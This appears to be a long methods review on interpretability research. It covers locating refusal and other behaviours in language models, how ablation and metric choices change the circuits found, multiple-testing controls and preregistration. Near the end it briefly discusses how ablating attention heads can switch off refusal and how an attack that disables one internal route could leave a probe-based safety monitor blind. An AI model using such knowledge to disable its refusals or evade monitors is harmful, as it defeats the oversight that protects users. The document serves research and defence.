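The amount of work involved doesn't fully explain the gap for refusal. The 211,200 runs in the earlier example are manageable for a model with 8 billion parameters if each run only has to produce the first token of the reply. They take much more work if the model has to write a full reply each time and a person or another model has to grade it.

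### When a targeted search is the better use of effort

With a fixed budget, searching more sites leaves fewer prompts for each one. Kendiukhov's exhaustive search used 81,300 ablated runs, enough to test 30 features on 2,710 cells each. With a Bonferroni correction applied to both searches, the 30-feature search could have detected effects roughly 16 times smaller relative to their spread. A targeted search is therefore better for subtle effects, if the researcher has good reason to expect them at the chosen sites.

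A targeted study is also better for testing an existing claim. If an earlier study has named a particular head as a safety head, ablating it on many new and varied prompts tests that claim more directly than ranking all 1,024 heads again. The large retest of candidate genes for depression was targeted too. When every measurement needs a long reply and careful grading, a targeted study may be the only practical kind.

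An exhaustive search is more useful when nobody has reliable evidence about where to look, or when the claim covers the whole model. A researcher who tests 30 features can report that one of them affects refusal, but not that it is the most important feature or the only one that does. Many projects can combine the two approaches by using gradients to screen every unit and then testing the highest-scoring ones exactly, as Syed and colleagues recommend. Some of the exact tests should go to randomly chosen units with low estimates, because any important unit that the gradients missed will have a low estimate.

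## How far the combined choices move the answer

The results of even an exhaustive search depend on how researchers corrupt the prompts, what they put in place of a removed activation, which output score they use, and how high a component must score to count. Researchers have measured the effect of each choice separately and, more recently, of many choices together.

### Corruption and output score

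Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways of corrupting a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". One swaps in a similar name ("The Colosseum is in"), and the other adds random noise to the vectors of the key tokens. They patched the MLP blocks of GPT-2 XL in groups of five adjacent layers. With noise, the effect of patching peaked clearly around layer 16, consistent with an earlier study that located factual recall in the early-middle layers. That peak almost disappeared with swapped names. A team would probably have reported where the model recalls facts if it had used noise, but might have concluded that recall has no particular location if it had swapped names.

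Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the mechanism under study. When GPT-2 small identifies an indirect object, certain attention heads copy the right name into the answer. On normal prompts, these heads give that name 0.58 of their attention on average. With noise, they give the two names 0.26 and 0.21. When the researchers swapped the names instead, the heads attended to whichever name now fitted, as usual. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words instead of adding noise where suitable words exist.

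The choice of output score also affects which heads researchers detect. Two heads in the same model make the right name less likely. In the corrupted run, the right name had a probability of only 0.03, so patching in one of these heads could lower it by 0.03 at most, which is hard to tell from noise. The researchers detected one of the two heads when they used probability, and both when they used a difference in logits, which has no lower limit.

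### The ablation helps define the task

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that no two of seven well-known studies used the same ablation method. They then used several methods to score the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues had identified for indirect objects. Wang and colleagues had reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. Other methods gave scores above 100%, where the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did, or below 0%, where it favoured the wrong one.

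Even the order of averaging and dividing changed the score. Suppose that on two prompts the model's logit differences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are both 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 80%, but averaging the percentages for each prompt, 50% and 200%, gives 125%.

Some of these differences aren't errors, because different ablations can test different things. Miller and colleagues show this with tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits are known too. One of these models computes what share of the characters so far are "x", and one of its edges carries only token positions, which are the same in every prompt. Replacing that edge's value with zeros (zero ablation) destroys this information, so the circuit needs the edge. But the edge seems unnecessary if its value is replaced with the one from another prompt, because that changes nothing.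 Conmy and colleagues had marked three search algorithms down for missing edges that matter only under zero ablation, although the algorithms used values from other prompts. When Miller and colleagues corrected the answer key to match the ablation the algorithms used, all three scored perfectly.

The circuit found for identifying indirect objects also depends on the ablation method. With zero ablation, the circuit must include the components that make the model predict a name. Replacing activations with their averages over similar prompts leaves that prediction intact, so the circuit only needs the components that choose between the names. Two teams could therefore report different circuits for what they both call the same task, and both be right.

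Researchers also have to decide which parts of a model to leave active when they test a circuit. In their study of word frequency, Makou and colleagues tested the edges shared by all five of their conditions. Accuracy across the five models ranged from 12% to 62% when they kept only those edges, and from 51% to 99% when they kept every outgoing edge of the same components, as many studies do. In the largest model, accuracy was 85 percentage points higher on the more lenient test.

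The threshold for keeping an edge mainly affects circuit size. Moving to the next threshold up or down made Makou and colleagues' circuits two to three times smaller or larger, but changed their main measure of transfer between conditions by at most 5.5 percentage points.

### Nearly sixteen thousand analyses of one task

In August 2026, Mahale published a study that varied all of these settings together, again for indirect objects in GPT-2 small. The plan, registered before the main run, combined seven search objectives, seven kinds of ablation, four sources of corrupted prompts, four output metrics, three thresholds, two prompt variants and five random seeds. Every option came from a published implementation. Two kinds of ablation don't use corrupted prompts, so there were 22 combinations of ablation and corruption instead of 28, and 18,480 specifications in total. One search objective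 crashed every time, which left 15,840.

These specifications produced a circuit in 7,561 cases (47.7%). In the rest, no circuit met the threshold. The failure rate was 0.3% under a metric called comprehensiveness and 63% to 78% under the other three metrics. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52% of the circuits instead of the planned 25%, and the overall results lean towards that metric.

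Mahale wrote fixed code to turn each circuit into a short claim of the kind that a company might file with a regulator. The claim states whether the circuit lies mainly in the early, middle or late layers, and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed. The flip rate is the chance that two specifications drawn at random lead to different claims:

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)},$$

where $N$ is the number of specifications and $n_c$ is the number that lead to claim $c$. Suppose that ten analyses locate a behaviour, and five say early layers, four say late and one says middle. The sum is $5 \times 4 + 4 \times 3 + 1 \times 0 = 32$, and $N(N-1)$ is 90, so $F = 1 - 32/90 \approx 0.644$. Two of these analyses, picked at random, would disagree 64% of the time.

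In the real study, the flip rate was 73.2%. The highest possible rate with nine claims is about 89%, which occurs when all nine are equally common. The analyses split almost evenly on the most basic point, with 47.9% placing the circuit mainly in the early layers, 43.6% in the late layers and 8.5% in the middle. If the claim covers only the layers and not size, the flip rate is 57.3%.

Mahale then calculated how much disagreement would remain if everyone agreed on one setting.

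| Setting held fixed | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Output metric | 59.4% |
| Kind of ablation | 70.1% |
| Search objective | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Source of corrupted prompts | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |

Agreeing on the output metric reduces disagreement more than agreeing on any other setting, but most of the disagreement remains. The random seed, which determines the sample of prompts, hardly matters. Other settings could easily change a claim that stays the same across seeds, so a team that repeats its search with only the seed changed might be too confident in its claim.

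### Large circuits and small ones

The pooled figures are hard to interpret because the circuits differ so much in size. Researchers determine size only indirectly, through the other settings. In this study it ranged from 10 edges to 10,000, almost a third of the model's 32,491. A third of the circuits had 10 edges, and another 27% had 10,000.

A difference in size limits how much two circuits can overlap, as measured by the Jaccard index. A circuit of 10 edges and one of 10,000 can't overlap by more than 0.1%, even if the large one contains the whole of the small one. Mahale reports a median overlap of only 4% between pairs of circuits and describes them as nearly disjoint. Based on the published counts, one circuit was at least 25 times as large as the other in about 47% of pairs, which limits the overlap in those pairs to 4%. The low median is therefore weak evidence of how much circuits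 of similar size overlap.

Circuit size also affects the claims. The table gives flip rates among circuits of the same size for six of the ten sizes, alongside the rates for random sets of edges.

| Edges in the circuit | Number of circuits | Flip rate | Flip rate of random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
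| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

All circuits with 10,000 edges led to the same claim, and so did all circuits with 5,000. If the two sizes share one claim, it must be "early layers, distributed", because no other claim was common enough to cover all 2,692 of these circuits. Random sets of that size touch all 156 components and also produce only one claim, so the claim probably reflects the size of the circuit more than the location of the behaviour. Of the remaining circuits, about 68% point to the late layers and 19% to the early ones. Much of the apparent contradiction between early and late layers is therefore a difference between large and small circuits.

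To remove the effect of size, Mahale dropped it from the claim and compared only circuits of equal size. The flip rate fell to 27.1% (95% interval 25.5% to 28.6%). The remaining flips are real disagreements about the layers, since two searches that each return ten edges, for example, can still find them at different depths. The 27.1% average also includes the two largest sizes, where no disagreement was possible in practice. Without those sizes, which are too large to explain anything, the choice of settings still changes the reported location about 45% of the time.

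The comparison with random circuits reverses in the same way. In the pooled figures, random sets of edges matched for size, with a flip rate of 67.7%, look more stable than the discovered circuits because large random sets nearly always lead to the same claim. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size on layers alone, the random sets flipped 38.2% of the time and the discovered ones 27.1%, so the searches do find something about where the behaviour occurs. The table shows that the discovered circuits' advantage comes from the smaller circuits. Between 500 and 2,000 edges, the random sets are more stable, but only because they touch almost everything.

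These numbers may not apply to other models or behaviours. All the searches used gradient-based estimates, so exact patching might give steadier results. But the grid left out some defensible options, such as Li and Janson's optimal ablation, and including them could add to the disagreement. Mahale had registered a smaller replication on Pythia-160M, with criteria for success fixed in advance, but had not run it when the paper appeared. How much the settings matter for refusal in a large chat model is unknown.

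### Two teams and one small network

Lan and colleagues argue for auditing standards using two contradictory studies of a network small enough to test on every possible input. The network has a single hidden layer. It receives two of the 120 permutations, or reorderings, of five objects and predicts the result of applying one after the other.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed in 2023 that the network does this by multiplying matrices. A representation assigns a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each permutation $a$ so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining permutations, or $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. On their account, the network looks up the matrices for the two permutations, multiplies them, and picks the answer that best matches the product.

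Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same task and architecture but reached a different conclusion. They noticed that the input to a typical neuron took only a few distinct values, and that each value corresponded to a coset, a block of related permutations such as all those that move a particular object to first place. On this account, each neuron helps rule out certain blocks, and enough neurons together identify the right permutation. Stander and colleagues found no sign that the network multiplies matrices, except in a trivial case where each matrix is a single number. They argued that most of the earlier team's evidence fitted cosets equally well.

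They also tested their account by changing the network, for example by replacing the function that sets negative inputs to zero with one that makes them positive. Accuracy stayed perfect and the loss fell, as their account predicted. But in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) later ran the same interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be right, and the results went in the same direction, so passing those tests was weaker support for the account than it had seemed.

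Wu and colleagues found that both teams had described real properties of the neurons. In one common representation, each permutation shuffles five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space. A neuron built from these vectors automatically fits the matrices that Chughtai's team had found, and it is also constant on cosets. Both teams had lacked a precise account of how the neurons work together. In the new account, the network needs one neuron for every pair of vectors, so a set of five vectors takes 25 neurons and a set of ten takes 100. This difference also explains why networks learn some representations more often than others of the same dimension.

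To check their explanation, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that uses it to guarantee a network's minimum accuracy without trying every input. Across 100 trained networks, the program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, about three times faster than testing every input. A similar program based on cosets guaranteed nothing for any network. Wu and colleagues caution that a failed guarantee is weak evidence against an explanation, because turning the explanation into a proof can involve overly pessimistic assumptions. Their own program also failed for about half of the networks, and many of those did not fit their explanation. Yet all the networks they examined had the properties both earlier teams reported.

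The dispute came from choosing which pattern to look for and treating a property of single neurons as an explanation of the whole network. Either team could inspect every neuron, and studying more neurons or prompts wouldn't have resolved the dispute. Wu and colleagues made progress by asking which combinations of the matrix entries each neuron used and by requiring the explanation to predict the network's accuracy.

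Researchers can also limit this flexibility by deriving the expected structure before they look at a trained network. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, used only the multiplication table to calculate the subspace where the network's input vectors should end up. Networks trained on this task normally memorise the training examples long before they can handle new ones. When the researchers confined the input vectors to the predicted subspace from the start, the median time to learn the general rule fell from 64,050 training steps to 150. Because they couldn't have fitted the prediction to a trained network, this result is strong evidence about the subspace. It doesn't show how the hidden neurons combine what the subspace contains, which was the point in dispute.

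### One mechanism or several

Two accounts of the permutation networks described parts of one mechanism, at least in the networks that Wu and colleagues understood. Researchers still disagree about whether the same is true of the many circuits found in language models. Makou and colleagues concluded that the different circuits they found for common and rare words were versions of one mechanism. Mahale considered the same explanation for the 7,561 circuits and rejected it.

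Mahale's main evidence is that the circuits got different examples right. Two circuits agreed on whether an example was right or wrong 60.3% of the time, but circuits that are each right fairly often will agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Identical verdicts give 1, and unrelated ones give 0. Here kappa was 0.015, so knowing which examples one circuit got right said almost nothing about another. It stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size.

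The two studies differ in ways that could explain both results.

| | Mahale | Makou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | Analysis settings, including the ablation and metric | How common the prompt words were |
| Search method | Gradient-based estimates | Patching edges one at a time |
| Circuit size | 10 to 10,000 edges | About 400 to 3,600 edges |
| Circuit accuracy | 51% to 95%, rising with size | At least 80% of the model's own accuracy in the four larger models |
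| Main test of sameness | Agreement on individual examples | Transfer of edges and activations between conditions |

Changing the ablation may matter most. If the task a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation, as Miller and colleagues argue, some of Mahale's circuits should behave differently even in a model with only one mechanism. Makou and colleagues used the same ablation for every search, so their circuits all had to perform the same task.

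Many of Mahale's circuits also performed poorly. The smallest were right about 51% of the time, which is close to chance if the test is to choose between two names. Circuits that don't do the task can't be used to tell whether the model does it in one way or several. The search method may have contributed, since Makou and colleagues found that a gradient-based search recovered only 2% to 15% of their larger models' accuracy at the sizes where patching recovered 79% to 99%. But poor performance can't be the whole explanation, because kappa was also close to zero for the large, accurate circuits.

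The two studies may not disagree about individual examples. Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples in the four larger models. Their circuits were correct on about 88% to 96% of examples, and at those rates two circuits with unrelated errors would agree on about 79% to 92%. The high agreement is therefore weak evidence for a single mechanism. The stronger evidence is that edges found with one set of words helped almost as much with others, and that activations copied between conditions still produced the right output.

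A low kappa isn't strong evidence for several mechanisms either. Two circuits could share the parts that account for most of the behavior and still fail on different prompts, because each leaves out different minor edges and so lets in different corrupted information. Mahale's seeds also selected different prompts, and the paper doesn't state whether both circuits in each pair were tested on the same ones. If they weren't, kappa would be close to zero whatever the circuits had in common.

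Makou and colleagues list three possible reasons why circuits vary. The search may be unstable, several small circuits may capture the same computation equally well, or the model may contain several independent routes to the answer. Their results directly support the first two. Only the third would mean that the model has several mechanisms, and testing it requires removing more than one circuit at once.

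The evidence favours one mechanism when only the words change. Reasonable settings can produce conflicting descriptions of how GPT-2 small handles indirect objects, but this doesn't yet show that the model has several mechanisms for them. To test this directly, researchers could run accurate circuits of equal size from Mahale's grid on the same prompts with the same ablation, then check whether edges found under one setting also help circuits found under another.

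## Controls that show whether a chosen site is special

Suppose a team wants to know where a chat model represents refusal. It tests one candidate direction at 5 token positions in each of 32 layers, and scores each of the 160 sites by its average effect over 100 prompts. Suppose also that no site has any effect, the results are independent, and each average has a standard error of 0.1 logits. At the 5% level, $160 \times 0.05 = 8$ sites will look significant on average, and more than 99.9% of such searches will find at least one. The highest score will average about 2.7 standard errors above zero, or 0.27 logits. In a single test, a score that high would have $p \approx 0.007$, so a reader who saw only the highest-scoring site would have little reason to doubt the result.

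### Choosing on some prompts and measuring on others

The team can remove this inflation by measuring the winning site again on 100 new prompts. Its new score will average zero and will be significant only 5% of the time, however many sites the team searched. But splitting 200 prompts in half makes each estimate less precise, with a standard error about 1.4 times as large as the full set would give.

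If some effects are real, the second measurement also shows how much of the first was noise. Suppose that true effects vary between sites with standard deviation $\tau$, that the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, and that both are normal with mean zero. The share of the winner's score that is real is then, on average,

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

With both at 0.1 logits, the best of 160 sites would score about 0.38 at first and about 0.19 on new prompts. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) tested a noise model of this kind on language models that rewrite a prompt several times and keep the best-scoring version. Across nine settings, the inflation was about the size the noise model predicted. The candidates were prompts rather than sites, but picking a winner inflates its score in the same way.

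Some studies need three sets of prompts. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) selects attention heads on one set, computes the activations that will replace their outputs on a second, and measures the effect on a third. If the second and third sets were the same, the replacement values could happen to suit the examples used for the measurement. The sets also share no names or sentence templates. If the selection and measurement sets shared a template, a site that responds to a quirk of that template would pass both tests.

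*ObserverBench* (2026) ranks 784 heads by where they attend, ablates only the top 32 on a separate set of prompts, keeps eight, and compares those eight with control heads on 256 further prompts. The chosen heads had a much larger effect than the controls. Searching in stages saves a lot of computing, but a head that matters without attending to the expected words is never ablated, however many new prompts are used in the later stages.

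Selection sometimes biases results against a paper's conclusion, so it can't have produced that conclusion. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) trains probes to detect underspecified questions and reports their results at the best layer for each new subject area. Picking the best layer makes the probes look better than they are, so it cannot explain why they transferred poorly to some subjects.

### Correcting for tests that overlap

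In a real model the 160 results would not be independent, because neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream. As an extreme case, suppose that all eight layers in each block of adjacent layers get the same score, so that the 160 sites amount to 20 separate tests. The average number of false positives is still 8, but they come in groups of eight. About 36% of searches produce none, and the rest produce about 12.5 on average. The highest score averages 1.9 standard errors instead of 2.7.

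Noise can produce a broad, smooth peak over several layers. *Hidden APIs in Language Models* (2026) chooses its layer using validation data, then publishes the whole curve so that readers can tell a plateau from a narrow, noisy maximum. Its plateau runs from about layer 16 to layer 23. The curve also peaks in the same region when averaged over several random seeds, which is more convincing evidence because noise shared across layers in one run would not produce that result.

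Bonferroni's correction ignores the overlap. For 160 tests it requires a score of about 3.6 standard errors, although about 3.0 would be enough for 20. A permutation method can find the right threshold from the data:

1. For each prompt, flip a coin to decide whether to reverse the sign of its scores at all 160 sites together. This erases any consistent effect but keeps the correlation between sites.
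2. Average over the prompts again and record the highest of the 160 scores.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times, and accept a site only if its real score beats 95% of the recorded maxima.

The coin flips rely on positive and negative scores being equally likely when there is no real effect. The textbook *Multiple Testing* (Hemerik, 2026) covers this family of methods under the name maxT. It also covers methods that let researchers pick a group of sites after seeing the results and still get a valid minimum for the number of real effects in it. For example, a team could report that at least six of its ten favourite heads have an effect, even if it hadn't named the ten beforehand.

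*SeqMaestro* (2026), a tool for analysing DNA and RNA sequences, reports how many features passed a given cut-off and how many would have passed with no signal present. Readers can understand this comparison without statistical training.

### Comparing the chosen heads with random ones

A site can pass all these tests and still be ordinary, because removing almost any part of a network may do some damage. Researchers therefore need a matched null, meaning the results for many random sites that resemble the chosen ones, for example in number and layer.

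Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, built such a control for GPT-2 small. The model saw four words, then the first three again, and had to predict the fourth. Huang used 100 examples to choose the five heads whose individual removal hurt performance most, then measured them on 100 others. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average. The average was 0.051 for random sets of five heads from the same layers, and none of the 1,000 random sets matched the chosen five. The random sets took no extra runs, because Huang had already measured all 144 heads and only had to average different groups of five. The comparison therefore covers only the effect of removing heads one at a time, not of removing five together.

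If $b$ of $B$ random sets do at least as well as the chosen one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{B+1}.$$

Ten random sets give a useful picture of the range, but the smallest p-value they allow is $1/11 \approx 0.09$. A test at the 5% level requires at least 19 sets, and correcting for multiple comparisons requires more.

Many studies use a single random set as a control, which can be badly unrepresentative. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that ablating one random set in Pythia 1B raised a score from 4% to 36%. Eight further random sets averaged 8%, and none exceeded 29%. In *Inherited Heads*, Das (2026) tested five random sets of heads in models that process audio recordings. Accuracy differed between sets by up to 64 percentage points in one model and by only 2.5 in another. A single set would have been adequate for the second model, but researchers can only learn this by drawing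 more.

Early layers cause much of this variation. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) removed six random layers at a time and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Perplexity averaged about 350 when layer 0 stayed in place and reached 204,370 when layer 0 was among the six. Choosing random heads from the same layers as the heads being tested does not fully solve this. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), one set of heads concentrated in layer 0 lowered a score by 38 points, but random heads from the same layers changed it by between −73 and +1 points, so the comparison cannot show whether the chosen heads are special.

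The result also depends on which properties the researcher uses to match controls to the chosen site. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) examines a head in Gemma 4 31B that did 2.8 times as much damage as heads with similarly large activations, but only 1.2 times as much as heads with similarly large output weights. The head apparently stood out mostly because it writes strongly to the residual stream. But if a head matters because it writes strongly, comparing it only with other heads that write strongly will hide a real difference.

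Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, show that the same heads can be special in one test and ordinary in another. They used 12 versions of an attention score to pick 12 sets of 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes text and images. In one test, they forced the heads to attend to a particular part of a picture and checked whether the answer followed. None of the 12 sets steered the answer significantly better than random heads from the same layers, whose scores on this test ranged from −0.34 to +0.84. In the other test, they stopped the heads from attending to the picture at all. For two of the sets, this cut the probability of the right answer by about 12 percentage points, while doing the same to 250 random sets had almost no effect, so the model seems to need the heads in those two sets.

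### Checks on the experiment itself

When removing a site seems to have no effect, the removal may have failed. In the audit of bias heads, software faults twice switched off the ablation without warning, and the check for such faults caused the second failure. Alam notes that the results looked just like a genuine null. Alam therefore used later runs only after confirming that the model's predictions and text had changed.

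But a change in the output doesn't prove that the right thing was removed. Huang found existing code that zeroed part of a layer's output after the layer had mixed its heads together. This altered the model's predictions, so the code would have passed Alam's check. However, the resulting head scores had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and none of the five highest-scoring heads were the same. Huang's tests confirm that the corrected code zeroes only the intended head, and that switching it off restores the original model.

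Alam used the heads outside the chosen set, called the complement set, as a positive control, which shows that an experiment can detect an effect when there is one. Changing the prompt can serve the same purpose. Without the role-play instruction Alam had used to provoke unfair answers, the share of unfair answers fell from 97% to 18%, so the measure could clearly change. Neither control rules out an effect too small for the experiment to detect.

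An intervention can appear to work because it has broken the model's output. In one of Alam's earlier tests, Qwen gave 98 unfair answers to 100 questions. After Alam removed a random set of heads, it gave 80 unfair answers, 2 fair ones and 18 that fitted neither label. If the 18 count as "not unfair", unfairness appears to fall from 98% to 80%. If they are left out, 80 of the remaining 82 answers are unfair, which is still 98%. A study should report unusable replies separately and set a limit on them in advance, such as Alam's, which excluded any result with more than 20%. This limit won't catch damage that leaves the replies readable but makes the model worse at other tasks.

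The final measure should also differ from the one used to select the site. A team that picks heads by their effect on the word "Sorry", and then counts replies containing "Sorry", may have found only the heads that produce the word. Testing on separate prompts does not fix this, because the same flaw affects both sets. The team could instead have people judge whether each reply gives the requested help. The measure also needs to be able to show a change. GPT-2 small got all of Huang's arithmetic questions wrong, so Huang used log-probability instead of accuracy.

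### Networks with random weights

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the logic of the salmon scan to BERT, an older language model, with all its weights set at random. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and looked for correlations between its activations and whether the review was positive. Many were significant at the 5% level without correction, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance. A correction for multiple tests should remove the correlations. The probe, however, succeeded because even a random network passes on some information about the words it receives.

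To allow for this, the paper runs the same method on the trained network and on 100 random copies, then computes a p-value with the formula for matched sets. For sentiment, probes beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but no layer was distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were. In a third test, of whether Pythia-160M represents the locations of places, the researchers kept the trained token vectors and randomised only the layers above them. A probe could explain about 45% of the variation in coordinates from the token vectors alone, and the trained model clearly beat the random copies only in its final layers.

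If a probe does no better on the trained model than on the random copies, it gives no evidence that training put the information in that layer, though the layer may still contain it. Random copies are less useful for causal studies of refusal, because a network with random weights writes gibberish and never refuses. A copy of the model from before its safety training would be a stricter comparison.

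The paper argues that statistics can fix several kinds of error but can't separate explanations that fit equally well. Larger samples and corrections deal with noise. Comparisons with random networks expose many claims that go beyond the measurement, such as saying that a model uses information when a probe has only found it. Reporting the remaining error shows when an explanation fits badly. But when several explanations fit equally well, like the many found for the XOR network, more data of the same kind will never separate them.

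The problem arises in a tiny model that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Circuits with only A, only B, or both all reproduce the model's behaviour perfectly. Choosing the smallest circuit wrongly discards the pair and leaves A and B tied. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 makes the model output 1, but the circuit with only B still outputs 0, which rules it out. Doing the same to B rules out the circuit with only A, leaving only the pair. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

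### Testing a whole circuit

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied three strict tests to six published circuits. The first checks whether the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other on an example. The second removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining network's performance is unrelated to the full model's, as it should be if the circuit alone performs the task. The third looks for unnecessary edges. The researchers add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the path's edges, and measure the change. An edge of the original circuit is unnecessary if removing it causes no greater change.

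| Circuit | Equivalent to the model | Nothing relevant outside it | No unnecessary edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits built in by hand | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Repeating a sequence, small transformer | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Python documentation, small transformer | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | Failed | Failed | Failed |

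Passing the first two tests means only that the researchers found no evidence against the circuit, and they did not measure how often a flawed circuit passes them. The failures are more informative. The researchers could remove about 20% of the edges in the indirect-object circuit and half of those in the greater-than circuit with little loss of faithfulness.

However, Shi and colleagues also compared these two circuits with 100 random circuits. Both were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, so they are far from arbitrary. A random circuit that large can still lack a few connections that the task needs.

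In the damage tests, removing either of these circuits did more harm than removing the entire model when the replacement values came from another prompt, but not under zero ablation. Damage from removal is therefore a poor measure of a circuit's quality by itself. Méloux and colleagues add that such tests evaluate one fixed circuit and don't show whether a second search would find it again.

### What success on new prompts leaves open

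The controls can show that a site has a real effect, larger than that of comparable sites, but not that it is the main site or the only one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that the effect of patching a component has one correct value for a given model, set of prompts and intervention, but that measuring this effect can't determine whether the mechanism is located in that component if other components could perform the same function.

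Huang's five heads matter for copying, but they may matter for almost every other task too. On new examples, removing them hurt copying more than removing any of 1,000 random sets of heads, and the ranking of all 144 heads was almost identical in both halves of the data. But removing the five heads also hurt arithmetic. Copying was harmed more than arithmetic, but the difference was not clearly larger than for random heads ($p = 0.078$), and the evidence was weaker still in a larger preregistered replication ($p = 0.274$).

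Das has the same limitation. The study picked 100 heads that could make an audio model describe a chosen speaker, and found that 66 to 74 of them also ranked in the top 100 of a related text-only model. Those shared heads steered the audio model nearly as well as all 100, which suggests that it inherited its mechanism from the text model. But a random sample of the same size from the 100 did nearly as well, so the experiment shows that about two-thirds of the heads are enough, but not that it matters which ones are used.

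Researchers have to compare a site with every other site of its kind, alone and in combination, before they can claim that it is the main one. Claiming that it is the only one requires removing it and showing that the behaviour disappears on varied prompts while other abilities survive.

### When a useful tool needs no unique explanation

Many researchers would say that an explanation only has to be useful, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares this practical outlook but points out that a test of usefulness still needs a null. A monitor that catches dangerous requests does its job even if ten other sites would have worked as well. But if a probe on a copy of the model with random weights catches as many, the monitor may be little more than a word filter.

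With that condition, the reply holds for several safety uses. A monitor for a known kind of misuse, backed up by other safeguards, needs good detection and false-alarm rates on new and varied prompts. An intervention meant to make a model refuse harmful requests more often should do so without making it refuse harmless ones. And if removing a few attention heads switches off refusal, the developer has found a real weakness, whether or not there are others.

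It fails when safety depends on there being no other route. In the tiny model with two components, A and B agree on every ordinary input, so a monitor that reads only A would make no mistakes in testing. An attack that disabled A would leave the output unchanged, but the monitor could no longer detect the behavior. An auditor who wants to certify that a model has no hidden tendency to deceive must also rule out other routes. An employer who must explain why a model rejected a job applicant has a related problem, because a real but minor influence could be mistaken for the main reason.

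Removing a dangerous ability is the hardest case because one remaining mechanism is enough to preserve it. After disabling the sites it has found, a team should search the altered model again, using new prompts and examining other kinds of components. If the model can still explain how to make a nerve agent, the first search was incomplete. Otherwise, the team should also check whether a little retraining restores the ability.

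## Fixing the search in advance and reporting all of it

A researcher whose site fails a control can try another layer, set of prompts or kind of ablation and run the controls again. With enough attempts, one may pass by luck, and a paper that describes only that attempt looks the same as a paper whose first attempt passed. Researchers can prevent this by fixing the search before they see the results they will use as evidence, and by reporting everything they tried.

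### Explore first, then test once

Researchers can still explore by setting some prompts aside at the start and trying any layer, metric or intervention they like on the rest. When a hypothesis looks promising, they write down the final test in a dated plan, called a preregistration, and then run it once on the prompts they set aside.

For a study of refusal, the plan might specify layer 12 at the last token of the prompt as the site, and use as its metric the share of replies that a human grader calls refusals. The researchers might predict that removing a chosen direction will lower this share by at least 30 percentage points, and by more than removing any of 1,000 random directions. The plan should also state how they will count garbled replies and which result would mean the hypothesis had failed.

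Researchers can also preregister an exhaustive search, specifying the threshold and the correction for the number of tests instead of naming a site.

### A layer frozen in advance

Eftekharizadeh (2026) kept exploration and testing unusually strictly separate in *What Would Falsify It?*, a study of whether a model, when explaining its answer, uses the information that caused it to give that answer. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying an expert had picked a particular wrong option. In the three main models, this sentence raised the share of answers naming that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the models' explanations rarely mentioned the expert. The information might still have influenced the explanations without appearing in them.

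Eftekharizadeh divided 2,116 questions into 202 for development, 298 for checking the design and 1,616 for the final test. A fixed formula assigned each question to a group based on its identifier, so nobody could move a question to a more convenient group. On the development questions, Eftekharizadeh measured how well each layer's activations predicted the option the expert had picked, then committed to using the best layer, without considering the effects of interventions. This was layer 3 in Qwen3-1.7B and layer 2 in the other models. The software ran the final analysis with three random seeds and then blocked further runs.

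The final test removed the information about the expert's choice at the frozen layer, or replaced it with that for another option. In Qwen3-1.7B, neither change had a detectable effect on how the explanation began. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the information had 0.28% of the effect of changing the expert's choice in the prompt. However, a direction fitted in the same way to shuffled labels produced 61% to 76% of that effect, and the plan had required this control to produce less than half.

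One result passed, in a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, where replacing the information had a larger effect than either control. But the replacement also changed the activations about three times as much as one control and twelve times as much as the other, which could explain its larger effect. Eftekharizadeh reported both the pass and this problem, and did not adjust the criterion.

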